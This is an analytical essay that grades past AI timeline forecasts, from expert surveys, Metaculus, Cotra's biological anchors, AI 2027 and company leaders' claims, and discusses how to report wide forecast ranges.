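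On these questions, researchers had no strong bias in either direction, but their forecasts weren't very accurate. They initially scored 0.19, where lower is better, and giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* acknowledges that the grading involved judgment. After publication, Levermore changed the verdict on two milestones, one about the game StarCraft and one about AI explaining its own moves in games. This raised the researchers' score to 0.21 and cut their lead over the 50% forecasts by a third.

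A balanced total can include large errors in both directions. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but language models could do that by early 2023. They also expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds by about 2019, but it hadn't done so by then.

Researchers have also revised their own forecasts in both directions. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, but the 2019 respondents expected it by 2034. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare between 2016 and their later surveys, 15 had moved later and three earlier. From 2022 to 2023, 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year earlier. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the same period. Researchers seem to have concluded from ChatGPT that HLMI was much closer, even though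 they thought most of the steps toward it were only slightly closer.

Levermore could use only the milestones that were expected by early 2023. Respondents in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, so a grader today could use about twice as many as Levermore did.

### The mathematics question

The largest known forecasting error in these surveys is about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

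The median answer was a wait of almost 30 years, and the actual wait was less than two. Events should arrive before the median forecast half the time, but this one was extremely early. A lognormal forecast with a median of 29.5 years and a spread of 1.1 gives about a 0.5% chance of arrival that soon. A much wider spread of 1.5 raises the chance to 3%. The logarithmic penalty is between 5 and 8 bits, far more than any HLMI forecast has lost so far from HLMI not having arrived yet.

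Other forecasters did better, though not well. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median for 2027 was 10%, a loss of 3.3 bits. The milestone was easier than AI solving a problem alone, and the panel answered later than the AI Impacts respondents. The experts also disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by then and another quarter giving 10% or less.

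Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given only a 7% chance for the end of 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, which he did in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala used famous unsolved problems in mathematics to explain why AI is hard to predict. People are fairly good at estimating work that only takes effort and money, they argued, but mathematicians rarely try to guess when somebody will have the insight that a major problem needs. If so, the 2054 forecast should have had a very wide range on both sides. The respondents erred more by giving early dates so little probability than by choosing a late median.

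This is still only one question, and it became well known because the forecast error was so large. Progress in mathematics may also be weak evidence about progress in physical work, which HLMI includes.

### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who joins. It has two long-running questions about AGI, often called the "weak" and "strong" versions. Both define AGI as a single system that can pass a fixed list of tests. The weak version's tests are a Turing test, a test of understanding ambiguous pronouns, the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The strong version's tests are a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, a broad set of exam questions, difficult programming problems, and the assembly of a complicated model car.

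Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that the average forecast for human-level AI fell from around 50 years away to around five between about 2020 and 2025. Sarma and colleagues report a similar fall even for criteria that include robotics. The wording was fixed, so a change of definition can't explain the fall, although the participants will have changed.

The median fell further than a coherent forecaster should have expected. A lognormal forecast from 2020 with a median of 50 years and a spread of 1.1 gives about a 7% chance of arrival by 2030. By 2025 the median was five years, which put that chance at 50%. A coherent forecaster who gave 7% in 2020 could have put at most a one in seven chance on ever raising it to 50%. So either something happened that the 2020 crowd had good reason to think unlikely, or its forecast was too late from the start. The second explanation looks more plausible,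 because researchers and modelers also moved their forecasts earlier, but one series of forecasts isn't enough to be sure.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the agreement between independent methods strengthens the case for earlier dates. It does so only a little, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and people who build models all saw the same chatbots in the same months, and many of them read each other's work.

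A drawback of the fixed lists is that they describe what people in 2020 thought would be hard. A system could pass an exam, hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car without being able to do a researcher's job. The Metaculus date is a forecast for those particular tests, so using it as a date for SAR or HLMI would be a mistake.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast the arrival of "transformative AI" with a calculation instead of intuition. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

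Nobody knew how much computation that was, so Cotra used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, and the highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution, about 10⁴¹. She gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which were based on training a neural network roughly comparable to the brain. She combined these with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets, and got a median of around 2050. Two years later she moved her personal median to about 2040.

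In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast. He thought that much of its reasoning had held up well, including the emphasis on scale, but that its date was far too late. The error came mainly from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but it fell much faster.

A mistake in a rate like this has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose that AI needs a thousand times more computation than anyone can afford, and that better algorithms have to close the whole gap. They would have to halve the computation needed about ten times, which takes 25 years at one halving every two and a half years, but a little over eight years at one every ten months. An error in the rate of software progress could therefore move the date by about 17 years, whether or not brains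 and evolution are sensible comparisons, which was the subject of a lot of the debate when the forecast came out.

Alexander's review evaluates the forecast's inputs, but it can't yet evaluate the date because transformative AI has not arrived. Turing's forecast had proved wrong by 2000, but in 2026 it is too early to say whether a forecast of 2050 is wrong.

### "AI is always 20 years away"

The joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away has some basis in the public predictions, but only 36% of those in Armstrong's corrected comparison were 10 to 25 years ahead, and 22% were more than 75 years ahead. It fits the surveys less well. Most of Michie's respondents expected a wait of over 40 years. From 2016 to 2024, the dates in the survey table moved 19 years earlier, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If experts always said 20 years, the dates would have moved about eight years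 later. The wait implied by Metaculus forecasts shrank by about 45 years in five years.

A constant wait wouldn't prove much anyway, since an exponential forecast correctly gives the same median wait every year.

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. A forecast of 2000 had failed by 2001, but nobody can yet show that 2061 is too late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks AI predictions more broadly, had settled five of its 11 predictions by September 2026. Four had missed, all because they were too early. They included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site sets out to log the "loudest" predictions, which rarely include modest forecasts of slow progress.

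### "Experts are always too slow"

The opposite view, that forecasts underestimate AI progress, has become popular since 2023 and has better evidence than the joke had. Researchers moved their HLMI date earlier in each of the last two surveys, the mathematics forecast was wrong by decades, and Cotra's calculation underestimated algorithmic progress. The panel behind Stanford's 2026 AI100 report concluded that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

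Forecasters have not always underestimated the speed of AI progress. The 2016 task forecasts would have scored worse if every date had been earlier, and some of the tasks took longer than expected. Experts' earlier public predictions mostly put progress too soon, at least among those whose dates have passed. The evidence that forecasts were too slow comes largely from the years after 2020 and from language, coding and mathematics, where a single surprise, the success of scaling up language models, could have caused most of the errors.

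Lists of what AI can do now also have a selection effect. They include only milestones AI has reached, so the surprising ones stand out. Finding the milestones that people expected by now but AI hasn't reached requires going back to the original surveys.

A revised forecast also doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong. The move in the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 shows that researchers in 2023 disagreed with researchers in 2022, and the later group could be wrong. If HLMI arrives in 2030, the 2016 median will have been 31 years too late and the December 2024 median 12 years too late. If it arrives in 2061, the 2016 median will have been correct and every revision since will have made the forecast less accurate.

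Disagreement over definitions makes these predictions hard to score. Language models began to pass versions of Turing's test in the mid-2020s, about 25 years later than he predicted, but hardly anyone took that to mean human-level AI had arrived. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear outline from a distance but no obvious edge up close. Decades-old forecasts of "human-level AI" may therefore never have an agreed date to be graded against.

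The surveys on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have a written definition, but their medians are still at least 15 years away, and their earlier dates provide little evidence. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If that year passes without HLMI, their forecast loses 0.15 bits on a logarithmic score, which is almost no evidence about whether 2047 was a good median.

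## The record of one- to three-year AI forecasts

Graders can check dozens of one- to three-year AI forecasts because the outcomes are known so soon. Most of these forecasts concern test scores, company revenue or the length of tasks AI can complete. Since 2022, forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores, but they have both overestimated and underestimated its effects in the wider world.

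### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It received 421 responses, which Epoch AI later analyzed. Most respondents had found the survey through X or the site's newsletter. Half the respondents thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, compared with 2042 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that winter.

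| Measure | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the forecast rise that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts set the score of 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
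| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

Epoch AI calls the SWE-bench Verified forecast fairly close, which is true in percentage points, but scores rose by little more than half as much as respondents expected. Some respondents had argued that companies train their models specifically for this test and that scores would soon approach the maximum. Progress on Cybench was much faster than forecast. Some respondents had thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on it because models that are good at hacking attract scrutiny.

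The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because OpenAI reported a score of 24% for its o3 model while people were still filling in the survey. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median forecast among those who answered before that report was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the date it was for.

Part of the revenue error came from AI Digest's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was probably about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, so the old figure could explain up to half of the miss, measured as a ratio. The rest came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which even this optimistic group didn't foresee.

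Errors in benchmark points and in dollars can be compared by converting them to months. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion, it passed $16 billion in early August 2025, about five months earlier than forecast. Assuming steady gains, Cybench scores also reached the forecast level five months early, and OSWorld scores three months early. RE-Bench and FrontierMath scores were less than a month early. At their 2025 pace, SWE-bench Verified scores would reach the forecast level about nine months later than respondents expected. The six errors average about one month early.

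AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The weapons figure was low partly because respondents doubted that AI would give much help to people without expertise. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill.

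Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher test forecasts than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected HLMI later did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The next table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved.

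| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat each group as one forecaster, the superforecasters lost 15 bits on these four outcomes and the experts lost 9. That difference would favor the experts by about 65 to one if the outcomes were independent. But all four outcomes resulted from better language models, and if they count as a single surprise, the ratio falls to a little under three to one.

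The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed much higher than either group expected. Experts in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

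Members of the public did much worse than experts and superforecasters. But individuals in those two groups failed to beat two rules that require no judgment: assume that nothing changes, and extend the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, so the rules' success doesn't show that they would have worked on AI.

### LEAP and Todd's review

The Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff at policy think tanks. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, graded his own forecasts and other people's. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts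 had also underestimated it but by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | At least 33%, soon after the December 2025 survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Public: 3 hours; experts: 3.4; superforecasters: 3.5; Todd: 6 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
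| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Most of the figures that both Todd and other sources report match. Epoch AI gives 40.7% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. Todd says AI reached the three-hour task length in April, while the Forecasting Research Institute says METR added that result on May 8. Todd may have used the date of the model rather than the date of the measurement.

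The programming test is the exception. Todd reports 53% by the end of 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The test's problems change over time, so the two figures may refer to different sets. Even 33% is what the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. That figure is also noisy because, according to a comment on the Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the comment adds that earlier models had between them already solved three.

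The task-length forecasts suggest why so many people were too low. AI could handle tasks of 1.5 hours when the Institute sent its questions on April 20, 2026. Doubling every seven months, the long-run rate, would give about 3.5 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what experts and superforecasters predicted. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the two rates. By the end of 2025 he had switched to the faster rate.

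Experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers on LEAP. When they disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress, but on eight-hour software tasks the superforecasters gave the earlier date. The public's median for those tasks was 2037.

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's better forecasts was a linear extrapolation of scores on ForecastBench, its benchmark comparing AI systems with human forecasters on questions about future events. In October 2025 the best AI system in the sample had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and AI was improving by about 0.016 a year. Closing the gap of 0.020 at that rate would take 15 months. The Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* therefore projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the Institute's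 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it probably had. The projected date was a few months too late, but the outcome fell well inside the interval.

### The interim grades of AI 2027

The authors of *AI 2027* had filled their scenario with dated numbers so that people could check it. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project based its estimate of a 65% pace on these categories:

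| Category | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test (SWE-bench Verified) | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Length of coding tasks | Growth toward a superhuman coder in March 2027 | On pace, or two-thirds of it, depending on the trajectory |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
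| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Well behind |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The group judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, coding agents had started to change programmers' work, and general-purpose assistants had struggled to find users. But several of these predictions were already true in April 2025, and the group admits that one long passage was "an easy one". The group also overestimated the leading company's lead, which is three to nine months in the story. It estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

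An earlier outside assessment was more favorable. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written around the start of October 2025, estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was six months old by then, so a one-month lag means progress ran at about 83% of the predicted pace. This assessment gave a lot of weight to whether events such as product launches had happened, and a scenario can get its events right even when measured quantities lag behind its predictions.

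By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised their central estimate from 65% to 75%. The increase was partly due to faster progress. AI had improved quickly in the first half of the year, and the story's early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, had held up well. But they had also stopped grading the mid-2025 test predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, on which AI had made only a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping forecasts whose dates have long passed is reasonable when the aim is to measure the current pace. However, the two estimates don't measure the same thing, so the increase overstates how much progress sped up.

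The August review also found larger errors in politics than in technology. In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, China's government brings the country's AI companies together in one national effort, but the review found no sign that this had happened. The leading American companies also had weaker security than in the scenario.

In November, Lifland and colleagues placed AI's speed-up of research at the scenario's April 2027, five months ahead of the story. Eleven months earlier, at the end of 2025, they had considered it the category furthest behind, at about the scenario's starting point in spring 2025. Together, the estimates imply that the speed-up covered two years of the story in 11 months, but more likely one of them was badly off, perhaps both. Nobody can measure the speed-up well, so a pace calculated from it shouldn't carry much weight in either direction.

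Other people had also expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi. In an earlier pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that progress would triple in speed before 2029, and 10 superforecasters gave 8%. Progress counts as tripling if "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The question is still open, but the two years would have to begin by about January 2027, and METR's estimate for Anthropic, though high, was nearer to double than triple.

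### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the coming years that he wrote in 2021. He and his colleagues mention it when introducing *AI 2027*. He had meant to continue the story to AGI, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

The essay is one person's five-year forecast, and people remember it because it impressed them, so readers should discount it for selection, as they should the famous failures of earlier decades. It also got some things wrong. An *AI 2027* co-author has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. More importantly, the essay ends before AGI arrives, so it can't directly support its author's AGI dates, though it is evidence that he understood where language models were heading. The year he wrote it, his median for AGI was 2029, and that forecast is still unresolved.

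### Company leaders' dated claims

The heads of AI companies make bolder forecasts than anyone on LEAP, but they rarely attach probabilities or say what would prove them wrong. The verdicts in the first, third and fourth rows of this table come from AI Forecast Ledger.

| Who | Claim | Due | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
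| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "may" write essentially all code | About March 2026 | No settled verdict |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AGI | End of 2026 | Open until December 31 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI "probably three to five years away", in January 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

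A loosely worded claim can get opposite grades. Altman's claim about agents is a miss in the table. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions in 2025, and its authors graded that prediction "fairly accurate". They cited Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming agent whose annualized revenue had passed $500 million by September 2025. The facts behind both verdicts are much the same, but the claims fail if an agent has to work like an employee and succeed if it only has to be a tool that does hours of work unsupervised.

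The most important forecast still open is Anthropic's. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research, proposes a test of the forecast. Powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research, most companies' remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote office jobs. Under this test, the forecast has failed if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

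In late 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He guessed that Anthropic meant around 50%, though its language varied. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes another statement, in which Amodei said "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. If Anthropic did mean 50%, the arrival of powerful AI by early 2027 would favor its forecast over Greenblatt's by more than eight to one, and non-arrival would favor Greenblatt's by a little under two to one.

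Anthropic had published few predictions for the months in between, so Greenblatt wrote some on its behalf by compressing the *AI 2027* timeline. On this schedule, AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as productive in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, and automates their work entirely by December. Anthropic's staff reported a coding speed-up of 4 times in April, which is ahead of the schedule, but in August Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times, which is behind it.

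Greenblatt's main argument for the 6% was that trends were too slow. He expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so by May. That result and METR's report should raise the estimate of anyone who started at 6%, unless something else has changed. But little time is left. Even the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 covers all of 2027, while Greenblatt's test ends halfway through that year.

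Todd suggests a rule for reading such claims: what leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18. Under this rule, Anthropic's two-year forecast becomes a range from early 2027 to early 2031, which is wide enough to fit the views of many people who think Anthropic is wrong. Todd also devised the rule after seeing how the claims had turned out, so it needs testing on new ones.

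Forecasts that AI will fail at a task also need grading. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that in 2025 AI would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy, such as writing 20 words with particular repetitions. Taylor marks this prediction as false in *2025 in AI predictions* and says it underestimated progress, especially from models that reason before answering.

### Short-range accuracy and AGI dates

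Until AGI arrives, nobody can check directly whether people who forecast test results well also know when it will arrive, so readers can't simply adopt their dates. Researchers can only check whether accurate forecasters share a view of the long run, and so far they don't. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who gave HLMI dates before 2030 scored about the same as those who gave later dates.

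Both results are weaker than they sound. The tournament compared accuracy with views on risk, but a person can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe. In the AI Digest survey, 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so it couldn't compare people who say 2030 with people who say 2060. Luck also hides real relationships when each person answers only a few questions. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as only 0.2.

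When whole groups are compared, however, those with earlier timelines did better. The tournament's experts were more accurate on AI than its superforecasters and gave AGI by 2030 a higher chance, 9% against 1%. (The question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.) AI Digest's respondents, who mostly expected HLMI around 2030, came close on several tests for 2025, while LEAP's experts, with a median of 2050 for AGI, were far too low on programming for 2026. This is some evidence in favor of the people with earlier dates, but there are only two comparisons, and the second is between different questions in different years. A period of fast progress also makes people who expected it look accurate, whatever their reasons.

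Many forecasters also disagree about the link between test scores and AGI. Epoch AI uses Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil's dates are later largely because he thinks test scores are weaker evidence of real usefulness, so a year of high scores doesn't necessarily count against his forecast. RE-Bench, for instance, gives AI tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Naam argues that nearly all tests share this flaw, because testers need tasks that a computer can mark. A forecaster can therefore predict every score in the first table correctly and still be decades off about when AGI will arrive.

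Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 respondents in the AI Digest survey, though her 2020 biological-anchors forecast had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. One person's record is limited evidence, but a reader in 2020 who trusted the date she forecast because of her skill at one-year questions would also have adopted that error.

Better evidence would come from questions about AI's usefulness that resolve within a year or two, such as how much it speeds up a company's research or how many jobs the company no longer fills because of it. The record on these questions is thin and uneven. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

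### Whether to move every forecast earlier

How much earlier the recent underestimates should move other AI dates depends on what kind of mistake the forecasters made. If progress jumped ahead once and then returned to its old speed, every later milestone comes earlier by the same number of months. If progress has become permanently faster, the remaining wait for each milestone shrinks by the same proportion, so distant milestones move the most.

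LEAP's experts expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2030. AI could manage 3.1-hour tasks in May 2026, and even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, about three years sooner than they expected. If the rest of their forecast stays the same, their median for AGI moves from 2050 to about 2047. But if all progress toward AGI is now 1.75 times faster, the ratio of a seven-month doubling time to a four-month one, their 24-year wait from 2026 becomes 14 years and the median moves to 2040. The evidence clearly justifies changing the eight-hour forecast, but it doesn't show which AGI date is right, because the experts may expect the later part of the wait to depend on reliability, cost or judgment instead of task length.

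Some forecasts have also been too high. Respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors graded in its first year. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters in an older Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in published research. Responding to that tournament by raising every forecast would have made some of them less accurate.

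Many forecasters have also already adjusted their forecasts. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Todd switched to the faster trend at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's November dates already reflect the faster test scores and METR's estimate of how much AI is contributing to them. Moving those dates earlier again because experts underestimated FrontierMath would count much of the same evidence twice.

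## How to report and read a short-timeline forecast

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that forecasters shouldn't sum up their AI timelines in a single year. Most people treat a year like "2030" as a deadline after which they may complain that nothing has happened, even if the academic who named it hoped they would take it as a median. A single year also hides the risks on either side of it. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, but he gave a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and a 10% chance of a wait of more than 25 years. If the named year passes uneventfully, people dismiss whoever named it, along with anyone who seems to hold similar views. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027 because of *AI 2027*.

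Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his curve to a policymaker, who concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion understates how informative the curve is, but thinks it summarizes the curve much better than "4 years" does.

Single numbers also make people seem to disagree when they don't. On Ord's own curve, people who worry about AI arriving soon are right that the world could change completely within a few years, and more conservative people are right that 10 to 20 years is likelier than just a few.

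Ord doesn't think a wide range lets officials choose the date they like. If a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't plan as if it certainly won't erupt, even though experts find that outcome credible too. Waiting for better evidence about AI timelines won't help either, because the uncertainty will probably last until it is too late for anything but a hurried response.

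### Objections to wide ranges

One reader of the essay had been telling friends that AI might transform the world "between 2030 and 2040", but most of them found this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That is easy to follow, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 40%. Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as US universities do for their applicants' test scores. The first reader thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of the people they knew.

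A reader also objected that most people working on AI risk should plan for an early date, even if their forecasts are spread over a wide range of dates. This reader gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argued that early arrival is more dangerous, that concrete plans are easier to make for a world much like today's, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late. This is a reasonable case for planning for an early date, but it doesn't justify telling the public that AI will arrive by then.

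The same reader also disputed how much expert disagreement should widen a forecast. Ord argues that anyone with a narrow curve must think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people see things more clearly. The reader replied that taking other experts into account made their own curve only a bit wider. How much it should widen depends on how much weight the other experts deserve. If a forecaster gives 28% to arrival by some date and equally trusted experts give 4%, averaging the two gives 16%. A forecaster who thinks METR's November report was decisive has reason to give less weight to experts who answered a survey in the spring. But the forecaster could be wrong about the report, so some widening is still justified.

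Some forecasters usually publish numbers close to their independent view, to avoid copying one another. This helps people who want to combine several forecasts, but someone who will act on just one needs the number adjusted for other forecasters' views. Forecasters should say which number they are giving.

### How audiences understand ranges and words

Research on how people understand forecasts supports the worry that wide ranges sound ignorant, though most of it concerns climate change and natural hazards and may not apply exactly to AI. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people forecasts from two invented teams of scientists. In one version, the first team predicted warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C and the second predicted 2.2 to 5.4°C. The second range lies inside the first, so it can't be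 more likely to contain the right answer. Yet when the researchers asked which forecast was more certain to be correct, only about 40% of people chose the wider one. Most people also thought, reasonably, that the wider range conveyed more uncertainty.

Admitting uncertainty can still increase trust. Howe and colleagues gave 1,174 American adults a prediction of sea-level rise (Stanford News, 2019). Some people read only the most likely amount, while others also read either the worst case or both the best and worst cases. Trust in the scientists rose when people saw both ends of the range, but not when they saw only the worst case. The benefit disappeared if the scientists added that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. This is a reason to give an early and a late date instead of Ord's "no idea". A forecaster who doubts their own model can move the two dates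 further apart.

Words such as "likely" are much less precise than they seem. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from under 10% to 100%. Ten of the 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One possible reason for the low figures is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high enough to worry about. People could read AI forecasts the same way, since a 10% chance of superhuman systems next year would alarm many of them. Readers could therefore interpret "likely" in Lifland and colleagues' November forecast very differently.

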